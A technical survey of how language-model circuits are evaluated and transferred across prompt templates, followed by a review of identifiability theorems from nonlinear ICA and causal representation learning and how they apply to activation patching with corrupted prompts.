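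Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the edges common to all five conditions at both the edge level and the component level. In the largest model, accuracy rose from about 12 percent at the edge level to 97 percent at the component level. In the smallest model, it rose by 22 points. Component-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit appear to work on every condition, because it restores connections that the discovery method had removed.

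Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found, in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, that faithfulness scores depend on how the researcher disables the parts of the model outside the circuit, and that a good average can hide poor results on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues have since traced many of the worst individual scores to a small denominator. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so the score can be extreme when the full model's effect on a prompt is small.

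Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 10 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit reproduces differences of 9 and 1.1. Dividing the circuit's difference by the model's for each prompt gives scores of 0.9 and 11, which average 5.95. Dividing the totals instead gives 10.1/10.1, a perfect score of 1. Wu and colleagues prefer totals because one tiny denominator can't dominate them, but errors in opposite directions can cancel, as the errors of -1 and +1 do here.

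A circuit can also score high on faithfulness without reproducing the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the published indirect object circuit for GPT-2 small. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, its faithfulness was 0.956. The circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those the model got wrong. When they instead used activations from sentences with three different names, faithfulness fell to 0.644, but agreement on the model's errors rose to 40.6 percent.

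This limits what successful transfer can show, because two circuits may both give the right answer on each other's prompts while leaving out whatever causes the model to fail on one template and not the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues partly address this by comparing circuits example by example. In models with at least 160 million parameters, paired circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of examples, and the results matched slightly more often for pairs from different bands than for pairs from the same band.

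### Transfer between templates

Changing word frequency is a milder change than changing the sentence template, so the results from the copying task may not hold across templates. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran the transfer test on variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found each circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5 percent of edges, and evaluated the circuit on 200 new prompts. In the entity-binding task, the model has to name the object in a given box, and in sequence completion it has to continue a repeated list.

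| Task | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but few test a change of wording. Of the 101 entity-binding pairs, 98 vary the length of the list or the position of the item in question. Across all tasks, 19 of the 136 pairs change only the word order, grammatical voice, punctuation, phrasing or vocabulary.

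The indirect object variants, which are the most relevant to templates, include reversing the order of the names, changing to the passive voice, adding a sentence, adding a third person, and replacing names with labels such as "Person X". All three models had at least one pair of variants where each variant's circuit failed on the other, and these failures included the change from names to labels. This is better evidence for different mechanisms than low overlap between circuits, because each circuit left out something that the other variant needed.

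One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. The copying task adds a third possibility, that one circuit kept more redundant edges. Rai and colleagues fixed the number of edges, so a difference in total size can't explain their results, but the same number may be more than an easy variant needs and too few for a hard one.

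Some one-way failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found by asking about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and 0.27 on the same question about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually as the positions moved farther apart, which fits a position-dependent mechanism better than it fits random selection among equivalent edges.

Circuit overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction had a lower median, 0.45, but many of the interchangeable circuits in the copying task overlapped even less.

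To decide whether a shortfall counted as a failure, Rai and colleagues estimated how much faithfulness would vary with a different sample of test prompts. The typical allowance, 5.6 percentage points, doesn't include the variation from finding the circuit again with new discovery prompts, so some of the smaller failures may not replicate. In the copying task, circuits from repeated searches had nearly identical accuracy on each other's prompts, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. That is reassuring, but accuracy is more forgiving than faithfulness because a circuit can lose much of the logit difference and still rank the right answer first.

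A single circuit can be faithful on a mixture of templates even if the templates don't share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by combining addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 and 0.60. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70. It worked on both tasks because it contained edges from both circuits, but you couldn't tell this from its faithfulness scores. When they used a cruder scoring method, the effect didn't appear in every mixture.

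They propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging. This separated the variants in all seven pairs that failed in both directions, but for the other pairs it didn't consistently reveal more structure than random groups did.

Even when a circuit transfers to new inputs, the shared components may not do the same thing. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found that a name mover head can keep its role across templates while carrying different internal signals. An edge-level circuit would include the same connections despite this difference.

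The two groups of agreement templates that Wu and colleagues found would be worth testing more fully. Their published transfer result covers one pair of prompts, with each circuit found from a single prompt. Finding several circuits for each template and evaluating all of them on every template would show whether circuits transfer less well between the groups than between repeated searches within a template. Using only templates that end in the corrupted noun would also remove the difference in position.

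## How many interventions are needed to identify hidden variables

The experiments so far show that different corruptions identify different components, but not how many corruptions would be enough. For a similar problem, exact counts are given by theorems from independent component analysis (ICA) and causal representation learning, which study how to recover hidden variables from the data those variables generate. If the theorems' assumptions hold, each set of prompts would correspond to one dataset in the theorems.

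Suppose hidden quantities $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ produce observations $x = g(z)$ through a function $g$. For example, $z$ could be the position and brightness of a lamp, and $x$ the pixels of a photograph. Researchers call $z$ the latent variables, or latents, and $g$ the mixing. An observer sees only $x$, in several datasets called environments. The distribution of $z$ differs between environments, but $g$ stays the same.

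The latents are identifiable if every explanation that fits all the datasets gives the same latents, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale, which no dataset can determine. If the mixing can be nonlinear, the observer can recover each latent only up to an invertible function of that latent alone, since $z_1^3$ carries the same information as $z_1$.

### A worked example with changing variances

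Take two independent Gaussian latents with mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear mixing $x = Az$ with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_0 = AA^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance matrix of $x$. For Gaussian data with mean zero, this matrix contains everything the observer can learn. But if $R$ is a rotation, $AR$ gives the same covariance matrix, because $RR^\top$ is the identity. A rotation of 45 degrees turns the columns of $A$ from (2, 1) and (1, 1) into (2.12, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0). This is a very different account of how the latents produce $x$, and it fits the data equally well.

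If a new environment sets both variances to 4, its covariance matrix is $4\Sigma_0$, which the rotated mixing also reproduces. No number of environments with equal variances could rule out the rotated mixing.

An environment with variances 4 and 1 solves the problem. Its covariance matrix is $\Sigma_1 = ADA^\top$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and

$$\Sigma_1 \Sigma_0^{-1} = ADA^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} = ADA^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 7 & -6 \\ 3 & -2 \end{bmatrix}$$

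The observer can calculate the matrix on the left side from the data. The right side shows that the columns of $A$ are this matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning. Here the eigenvectors are (2, 1), stretched by 4, and (1, 1), stretched by 1. Because the two stretch factors differ, the directions are unique, and only the order and scale of the latents remain undetermined.

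With three latents, an environment with variances (4, 1, 1) identifies the first column of $A$. The other two columns share the factor 1, so any direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector, and the second and third latents remain mixed. Adding an environment with variances (1, 4, 1) separates them. A single environment with variances (9, 4, 1) would also separate all three latents.

In this setting, two latents remain mixed only if every environment multiplies their variances by the same factor. Two environments besides the baseline are therefore enough to separate four latents. For example, variance factors of (4, 4, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 4, 1) give each latent its own pattern of changes. Separating the latents depends on intervention diversity, which is how much the environments vary in the combinations of latents they change or the amounts they change them by.

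### Nonlinear mixing

The calculation above assumes that the mixing is linear. If $g$ can be any smooth invertible function, a single environment leaves far more than a rotation undetermined. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, and the two numbers together determine the person's weight. The independent latents could therefore be height and weight percentile for that height, or weight and height percentile for that weight, and independence alone can't determine which pair is right.

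Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, showed that enough variation between environments removes this freedom. They label each environment with a value $u$ and assume that the latents are independent within each one:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i(z_i, u)$$

Each $q_i$ is the log density of one latent. For a given point $z$ and environment $u$, they collect the slopes and curvatures of these functions in a vector of length $2d$:

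$$w(z,u) = \left( \frac{\partial q_1}{\partial z_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial q_d}{\partial z_d}, \; \frac{\partial^2 q_1}{\partial z_1^2}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 q_d}{\partial z_d^2} \right)$$

Their variability condition for $d$ latents requires $2d+1$ environments $u_0, \dots, u_{2d}$ for which the $2d$ differences $w(z,u_j) - w(z,u_0)$ are linearly independent at every $z$, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others. The condition therefore calls for five environments with two latents and 21 with ten. When it holds, their method recovers every latent up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each one, given unlimited data. The theorem shows that this many environments are enough when the condition holds, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail.

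Changing only the variances of zero-mean Gaussian latents can never meet the condition. For a latent $z$ with variance $v$, the slope of the log density is $-z/v$ and the curvature is $-1/v$. The slope is always $z$ times the curvature, so the two can't change separately. With $d$ latents, the differences can point in at most $d$ independent directions, half the number required. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs whenever an environment affects each latent's distribution through a single parameter in an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.

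They also remark that the condition excludes Gaussian latents whose mean and variance both change, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. With mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the slope is $(\mu - z)/v$ and the curvature is still $-1/v$. Changing $\mu$ alters the slope but not the curvature, so the two can vary separately, and $2d+1$ suitably different environments do satisfy the condition.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for exponential families that also covers one-parameter changes. If each of the $d$ latents has a distribution with $k$ changeable parameters, it requires $dk+1$ environments whose parameter differences are linearly independent. Two latents that change only in variance therefore need three environments. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) qualify, but (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) don't, because the second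 change is a multiple of the first.

This identifies a set of functions of the latents, called sufficient statistics, up to a linear transformation. For a Gaussian with mean zero and changing variance, the statistic is $z_i^2$. Khemakhem and colleagues note that the linear transformation often only reorders the statistics, unless the environments only shift the means. In that case, as in the rotation example, two Gaussian latents with a fixed variance of 1 can be rotated into two other independent Gaussians whose means also move, no matter how many environments there are.

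### Changing one variable at a time

The rotated explanation remains consistent with a shift in means only because any mean may change in any environment. Suppose instead that the observer knows that only one latent changed and that its mean rose by 1. If the explanation is rotated by 45 degrees, both latents' means would have moved by 0.71, so the observer can reject the rotation using the same data as before.

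This assumption lowers the required number of environments. Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) proved in *Causal Component Analysis* that independent latents with any smooth invertible mixing are identifiable from a baseline and $d-1$ interventions, each on a different latent, and that $d-2$ are not enough. The last latent doesn't need its own intervention because it is the only one that never changed. Ten latents therefore require ten datasets including the baseline, compared with 21 under the variability condition.

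The result requires each intervention to change the slope of the latent's log density almost everywhere:

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_i}{\partial z_i} \neq \frac{\partial \ln \tilde{p}_i}{\partial z_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the latent's normal distribution and $\tilde{p}_i$ its distribution after the intervention. Liang and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. In their counterexample, two latents have distributions that are flat over the same square region in every environment. An alternative explanation can swirl the points inside that region around its center, which mixes the two latents there without changing any of the observed distributions. An intervention can therefore fail to separate latents in one range of values even if it changes their distributions elsewhere.

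### Hidden variables that cause one another

Independence is often unrealistic. In causal representation learning, latents can influence one another along the arrows of a graph without loops. If an arrow runs from $z_2$ to $z_1$, then $z_2$ is a parent of $z_1$, and a latent's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. An intervention changes how a latent arises, and there are three main kinds:

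- A soft intervention changes how the latent depends on its parents.
- A perfect intervention removes that dependence, but the latent still varies at random. Some papers call this a hard intervention.
- A do-intervention sets the latent to a constant.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied the case in which both the causal links and the mixing are linear. One of their examples has a latent $z_2$ with variance 1 and a second latent $z_1 = -z_2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance 1. The observations are

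$$x_1 = -2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad x_2 = 2z_1 - z_2$$

Substituting for $z_1$ gives $x_1 = -2\varepsilon + 4z_2$ and $x_2 = 2\varepsilon - 3z_2$. The same data could therefore come from a second model with latents $\varepsilon$ and $z_2$, neither of which causes the other. Reducing the variance of $z_2$ to 1/4 doesn't distinguish the models, because both give the same new covariance matrix. The latent $z_2$ could influence $x$ through a causal link or through the mixing, and changing $z_2$ alone can't show which.

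A perfect intervention on $z_1$ can distinguish the two models. Suppose it cuts the link from $z_2$ to $z_1$ and leaves $z_1$ with variance 1. In the first model, the weight of $z_2$ in $x_1$ falls from 4 to 2, and the variance of $x_1$ falls from 20 to 8. The second model has no link to cut, so $z_2$ still contributes 16 to the variance of $x_1$, which can't fall to 8.

Squires and colleagues proved that a baseline and one perfect intervention on each of the $d$ latents are enough to identify the graph, the latents and the mixing in this linear setting. In the worst case, all $d$ interventions are necessary, because some models remain indistinguishable with only $d-1$. The observer doesn't need to know in advance which latent each intervention targeted.

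Their proof works with precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. Intervening on a latent without parents changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank 1, which means that a single direction accounts for the whole change. Intervening on a latent with parents gives a change of rank 2. In the example, reducing the variance of $z_2$ changes the precision matrix by

$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{bmatrix} = 3 \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

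This shows that $z_2$ has no parents and is proportional to $x_1 + x_2$. In the environment that cuts the link, $z_1$ is uncorrelated with $z_2$, and the only combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with that property, up to scale, is $x_1/2 + x_2$. With more latents, the algorithm continues from causes to effects.

Soft interventions identify less because they don't remove the link from $z_2$ to $z_1$. If an intervention on $z_1$ only halves the strength of that link, the observer can tell that $z_2$ influences $z_1$, but can't tell $z_1$ apart from $z_1 + c z_2$ for an unknown number $c$. One soft intervention per latent therefore identifies which latents are ancestors of which, but not whether the influence is direct. Even this requires the intervention to change the strength of a link, because if it only changed the variance of $\varepsilon$, the model without a link could also explain the result.

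### Knowing the graph in advance

Liang and colleagues found that knowing which latents cause which usually doesn't reduce the number of interventions needed to identify them. They assume the observer knows the graph and the target of each intervention, but allow any smooth invertible mixing and any smooth latent distributions with full support. One perfect intervention per latent, along with a baseline, identifies each latent up to an invertible function of that latent alone. With only $d-1$ interventions for $d$ latents, identification fails if the latent without an intervention has a parent.

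In the two-latent example, knowing the graph isn't enough to identify the latents. The graph has an arrow from $z_2$ to $z_1$ but doesn't specify the strength of the link, so replacing $z_1$ with $z_1 + 5z_2$ and adjusting the mixing gives another model with the same arrow and the same data. An intervention on $z_1$ is needed to determine how much of the apparent link is between the latents and how much comes from the mixing.

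With one soft intervention per latent, each recovered variable can be a mixture of the true latent and its ancestors. In a chain where $z_1$ influences $z_2$ and $z_2$ influences $z_3$, the third recovered variable can depend on all three. Liang and colleagues showed that six suitably varied soft interventions on $z_3$ would remove $z_1$ from this mixture but leave $z_2$, the direct parent of $z_3$. A single perfect intervention on $z_3$ would remove both $z_1$ and $z_2$.

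*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) extends the linear theory to latents that influence one another in loops, as competing firms' prices do. It assumes an unknown graph, non-Gaussian noise and interventions that each change how one latent responds to the others. Interventions on all $d$ latents are generally necessary, but $d-1$ are enough if the untouched latent is a direct parent of every other latent. These counts exclude extra measurements that align the environments. Environments that only shift the latents by known amounts can't replace interventions that change a latent's responses, because they reveal each latent's total effect on $x$ without separating the links between latents from the mixing.

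### When soft interventions reveal more

Soft interventions are weak partly because of linear links between the latents. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mixing linear but lets the latents influence one another nonlinearly, for example through two-layer neural networks. One soft intervention per latent is then enough to recover the graph exactly, including which links are direct, although some latents can remain mixed with others. One perfect intervention per latent also recovers the latents themselves, up to order and scale.

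Their method uses the score, the gradient of the log density. The log density of the latents is a sum with one term for each latent, and each term involves only that latent and its parents:

$$\log p(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p_i(z_i \mid z_{\text{parents of } i})$$

An intervention on $z_i$ replaces one term, so the score changes only in the coordinates for $z_i$ and its parents. Unmixing the data incorrectly usually spreads this change over more coordinates. The method therefore searches for the unmixing that makes the fewest coordinates change across environments. This can fail when the links are linear, because changes in different coordinates may be proportional, so a wrong combination of latents can make them cancel. With sufficiently nonlinear links, no fixed combination cancels them at every point.

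### Two interventions on each variable

In the hardest setting, the graph and the intervention targets are unknown, the latents can have arbitrary distributions, and the mixing is nonlinear. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen et al., 2023) proves that two different perfect interventions on each latent are enough for identifiability in this setting, or $2d$ interventions for $d$ latents. The result also needs technical conditions that rule out coincidences, such as a causal influence that happens to leave no statistical trace. The latents are identified only up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

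A short calculation shows what the second intervention adds. The density of $x$ in any environment is the density of $z$ multiplied by a factor that depends only on the mixing. Suppose that two environments contain different perfect interventions on $z_i$, which give it the densities $q_i$ and $q_i'$. All the other terms are the same in both, and so is the mixing factor, so dividing one density of $x$ by the other leaves

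$$\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)} = \frac{q_i(z_i)}{q_i'(z_i)}$$

The observer can estimate the left side without knowing the mixing or the graph, and the right side depends only on $z_i$. If the observer compares one perfect intervention with the baseline, the denominator becomes $p_i(z_i \mid z_{\text{parents of } i})$, and the ratio generally also depends on the parents. Liang and colleagues needed only one perfect intervention per latent because their observer knows the graph and therefore knows which latents the ratio could depend on.

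### Changing several variables at once

Interventions often affect more than one latent variable. For example, a drug meant for one protein may alter others. In such cases, the most useful information is which groups of latents changed together.

Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, analyzed linear mixing of $d$ latents when each intervention can target several latents and the observer doesn't know which. They represent each environment's targets as a column of ones and zeros, and require $d$ linearly independent columns. Given a baseline environment without interventions, perfect interventions identify each latent up to order and scale, provided that the noise in each latent is additive. Soft interventions leave each latent mixed with its ancestors. These are the same guarantees as with $d$ interventions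 on single latents.

For three latents, suppose that the environments target {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No environment changes the first latent alone, but the observer can reconstruct that change:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

This works because the change in score from a joint intervention is the sum of the changes from its separate targets. Adding the first and third environments' changes and subtracting the second's therefore gives twice the effect of intervening on latent 1 alone. If the targets were {1, 2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}, the first two latents would always be targeted together, and no combination could separate their effects.

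The addition also requires an intervention on a given latent to have the same effect in every environment that includes it. If latent 1 changed one way alongside latent 2 and another way alongside latent 3, the terms would no longer cancel. Varici and colleagues leave open whether $d$ independent columns are necessary.

Liang and colleagues considered repeated interventions on the same group of latents. They need $n$ sufficiently different interventions on the whole group to separate its $n$ independent latents from the rest, and $2n$ to separate those latents from one another, because the variability condition must then hold within the group.

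When the interventions are both soft and random, the guarantees are weaker still. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, divided the latents into those that sometimes change and those that never do. In their main result on joint interventions, the mixing is a polynomial, and each environment changes the noise variance of one latent and a randomly chosen partner. To separate the two sets with probability $1-\delta$, the number of interventions for each latent must exceed

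$$\frac{\log(d/\delta)}{\log\left(1/(1-\tfrac{1}{2d})\right)}$$

For 10 latents and a probability of 95 percent, this comes to 104 interventions per latent, or just over 1,000 environments. Even then, the unchanged latents are separated only from the changing ones and can remain mixed with each other, as the second and third latents did in the example with variances (4, 1, 1). That many interventions are sufficient for random pairs, but well-chosen pairs might need far fewer.

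### Why fixing variables takes fewer environments

In the variance example, two environments besides the baseline were enough to identify four independent latents because each latent had its own pattern of changes. A similar shortcut works for causally linked latents if the interventions set their targets to constants.

One way to choose interventions is to give each latent a different binary label and create two environments for each digit position. One environment fixes every latent with a 1 in that position, and the other fixes every latent with a 0. For any two latents, some environment then fixes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Researchers call such a design strongly separating. For $d$ latents, it takes $2\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ environments, which is 6 for 8 latents and 20 for 1,000. Varici and colleagues describe an earlier theorem that this many do-interventions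 are enough to identify the latents if the mixing is linear.

A constant latent contributes nothing to the variation in $x$. Take four latents with mixing columns $b_1$ to $b_4$. If latents 3 and 4 are constant, $x$ varies only in the plane that $b_1$ and $b_2$ span. If latents 2 and 4 are constant, it varies only in the plane of $b_1$ and $b_3$. The two planes meet in a line along $b_1$. Each environment rules out about half of the remaining latents, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of $d$.

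After a perfect intervention, by contrast, the target still varies at random, so the observations in every environment fill the whole space that the columns span. With no smaller planes to intersect, the observer has to rely on changes in the distribution, which can have more than one explanation.

Varici and colleagues proved that a strongly separating design can fail for this reason. Their proof uses two latents and two environments, one for each target. The following numbers illustrate it. In the first model, $z_1$ influences $z_2$, and the observations are simply the latents:

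- Environment 1 gives $z_1$ a variance of 4, and $z_2$ equals $z_1$ plus noise with variance 6.
- Environment 2 cuts the link and gives both latents a variance of 1.

The covariance matrices of $x$ are

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 10 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second model has two independent latents whose mixing columns are (1, 2) and (2, −1), each divided by $\sqrt{5}$. It produces the same matrices if the latents have variances of 12 and 2 in environment 1 and both have variance 1 in environment 2. The eigenvector calculation from the variance example would find this second model. Independent latents can produce any two invertible covariance matrices, whether or not the true latents influence each other.

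This counterexample works only without baseline data. If the normal variance of $z_1$ is 1, the first model predicts a variance of 7 for $x_2$ without interventions, while the second predicts 1.2. With baseline data and perfect interventions on both latents, the theorem of Squires and colleagues guarantees identification. The counterexample shows that strongly separating perfect interventions aren't enough without a baseline. It doesn't settle whether a baseline and a logarithmic number of such interventions would be enough for many latents.

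### Few environments and limited data

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, proved that about $\log d$ environments can identify the graph, the latents, the mixing and the targets, even if each environment affects several unknown latents. The result assumes that the links and the mixing are linear, but the noise can have any distribution. In the worst case, a number of interventions proportional to $\log d$ is necessary even if the observer sees the latents directly and knows every target.

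The interventions remove both the links into a latent and its noise, so they are in effect do-interventions. The theorem also requires data at two noise levels, with the noise of each latent changing by a different factor, as in the variance example. The same eigenvector calculation recovers the total effect of each noise source on $x$ from the two noise levels in the baseline, and the do-interventions then separate the links from the mixing. The theorem needs few environments, but it places a strong condition on their diversity, since one of the changes must affect all $d$ latents by different amounts.

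Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. When data are limited, the differences between environments matter even more. In the variance example, an environment with variances (1.1, 1) identifies the mixing with unlimited data, just as (4, 1) does. But the gap between its two stretching factors is 0.1 instead of 3, so a small error in the estimated matrix rotates the recovered directions about 30 times as far as it would with (4, 1).

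Lee and colleagues give explicit error bounds for finite samples. They know of only one earlier work that does so. That work covers interventions on single latents, and its error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

Simulations also show that a method can be inaccurate in practice even when identification is guaranteed. Varici and colleagues tested their method on linear Gaussian latents with 100,000 samples per environment. With perfect interventions and 10 observed variables, the average correlation between true and recovered latents was 0.98 for 4 latents and 0.87 for 8. The graphs were less accurate. For 8 latents, the recovered graph differed from the true one by an average of 9.7 edits, although the true graphs had only about 14 links. Squires and colleagues used between 1 million and 100 million samples to recover a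 10-latent model they had fitted to gene activity in lung cancer cells. Both studies had enough environments, so the remaining errors came from estimation.

### The results compared

The following table lists how many interventions each theorem requires, not counting any baseline. The column for 10 latents gives each formula's value at $d = 10$.

| Result | Mixing and latents | Interventions | For 10 latents | What remains open |
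|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | Nonlinear mixing, independent latents | $2d$ changes that meet the variability condition | 20 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Nonlinear mixing, independent latents with $k$ changeable parameters each | $dk$ linearly independent changes | 10 if $k=1$, 20 if $k=2$ | A linear transformation of the sufficient statistics, often only their order |
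| Liang and colleagues, independent latents | Nonlinear mixing, known targets | $d-1$, each on one latent | 9 | An invertible function of each latent |
| Liang and colleagues, linked latents | Nonlinear mixing, known graph and targets | $d$, each on one latent | 10 | Perfect: an invertible function of each latent. Soft: mixing with ancestors |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear mixing and links | $d$, each on one latent | 10 | Perfect: order and scale. Soft: which ancestors are direct parents, and mixing with ancestors |
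| Dadgostari and Nazemi | Linear mixing and links, with loops | $d$, or $d-1$ if the untouched latent is a parent of all others | 10 or 9 | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Linear mixing, nonlinear links | $d$, each on one latent | 10 | Perfect: order and scale. Soft: mixing between some latents |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear mixing, any links | $2d$ perfect, two on each latent | 20 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent |
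| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | Linear mixing, several unknown targets | $d$ with linearly independent targets | 10 | Perfect: order and scale. Soft: mixing with ancestors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial mixing, random pairs of targets | About $2d^2\log(d/\delta)$ soft | Just over 1,000 for 95 percent probability | Mixing among the latents that never change |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear mixing and links, several unknown targets | About $\log d$ do-interventions, each at two noise levels | 8 with binary labels | Order and scale |

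## Whether the theorems apply to corrupted prompts

A researcher who records a model's activations on several sets of corrupted prompts has data much like the environments in the theorems. The latent variables are whatever the activations encode, such as which name repeats in a sentence, and each kind of corruption changes some of them. The two settings line up as follows:

| In the theorems | In a patching study |
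|---|---|
| Latent variables $z$ | What the activations encode |
| Observations $x$ | The activations at a chosen layer |
| Mixing $g$ | How the network turns those variables into activations |
| Environment | A set of prompts corrupted in the same way |
| Intervention | The edit that produces the corrupted prompts |
| No counterpart | The patch |

Patches have no counterpart in the theorems, where the observer sees $x$ without changing it. All the results compared in the last section are therefore about the corruption. They give conditions under which activations from several sets of prompts determine the underlying variables. They don't establish whether the output depends on those variables, which a patch can test.

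A patch could serve as an intervention in the theorems' sense if the researcher also recorded later activations. Patching a head in layer 5 changes everything computed from it, so the activations in layer 9 would form a new environment. But the patch would target a head, and the researcher is usually trying to find out whether that head corresponds to a single variable.

### When two sets of prompts are one environment

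Some patching experiments contain only one environment. Zhang and Nanda's factual recall test ran each pair of prompts in both directions, so the clean and corrupted sets contain the same prompts and their activations have the same distribution. Theorems that depend on comparing different distributions therefore can't be applied to this test.

In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022), Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues proved that pairs of observations from before and after an intervention can identify the latent variables and their causal links, even if the observer doesn't know what changed in each pair. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) notes that such pairs carry much more information than the distributions alone.

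In most sciences, pairs are hard to obtain because they require seeing the same case twice with little else changed, but a researcher can easily write a pair of prompts. This makes the paired theorem the closest match to activation patching. However, according to the 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, the theorem requires interventions that are perfect and that each change only a few variables.

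### What the assumptions require of a prompt

Many of the theorems assume that each intervention changes one latent, but a word swap often changes several. In the indirect object task, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the repeated name, the position of its first mention and the correct answer. Data from this edit alone can't separate the three. Varici and colleagues' theorem on joint interventions allows such edits only if other sets of prompts change the latents in different combinations.

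*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from sparse shift autoencoders, which learn concepts from pairs of texts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, without knowing how many changed in each pair. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them.

Perfect interventions are a bigger difficulty. A researcher can choose the names in a sentence freely, so edits to the names are perfect interventions. But whether a name repeats depends entirely on the names, so no edit can change it while leaving the names alone. If the model computes a "repeated name" signal, editing the prompt changes that signal only through its causes. A patch can break this dependence by copying the signal into a sentence where no name repeats.

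Soft interventions identify much less than hard ones, and *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that this limit also holds for nonlinear mixing. Prompt edits are therefore better suited to identifying variables that the prompt's writer controls than variables that the model computes in intermediate steps.

Several theorems also require full support, which means that every combination of latent values can occur. Names and positions in the indirect object task combine freely, but landmarks and cities don't, because a true statement can't place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes a related approach that relies on rectangular support, in which the range of each latent doesn't depend on the values of the others, but landmarks and cities don't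 meet this condition either.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* also assumes latents that vary continuously and have a probability density, but the position of a name in this task has only two values. Conditions on the slope of a log density don't apply to such a variable, so theorems of this kind are at best an analogy for it.

Invertible mixing means the activations determine the latents. This is plausible for a whole layer, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different inputs different activations at every layer, ignoring rounding. It is less plausible for one attention head. A head that attends mainly to "Mary" may output almost no information about "John", and then its output can't determine both names. *Nonparametric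 Identifiability* also assumes that the number of latents is known, which is rarely true for a language model.

Finally, the mixing must be the same in every environment. Although the model's weights are fixed, the path from a variable to the activations can differ between environments. In the subject-verb agreement prompts, for example, the path depends on where the template places the noun, so templates that place it differently have different mixings when observed at the last position.

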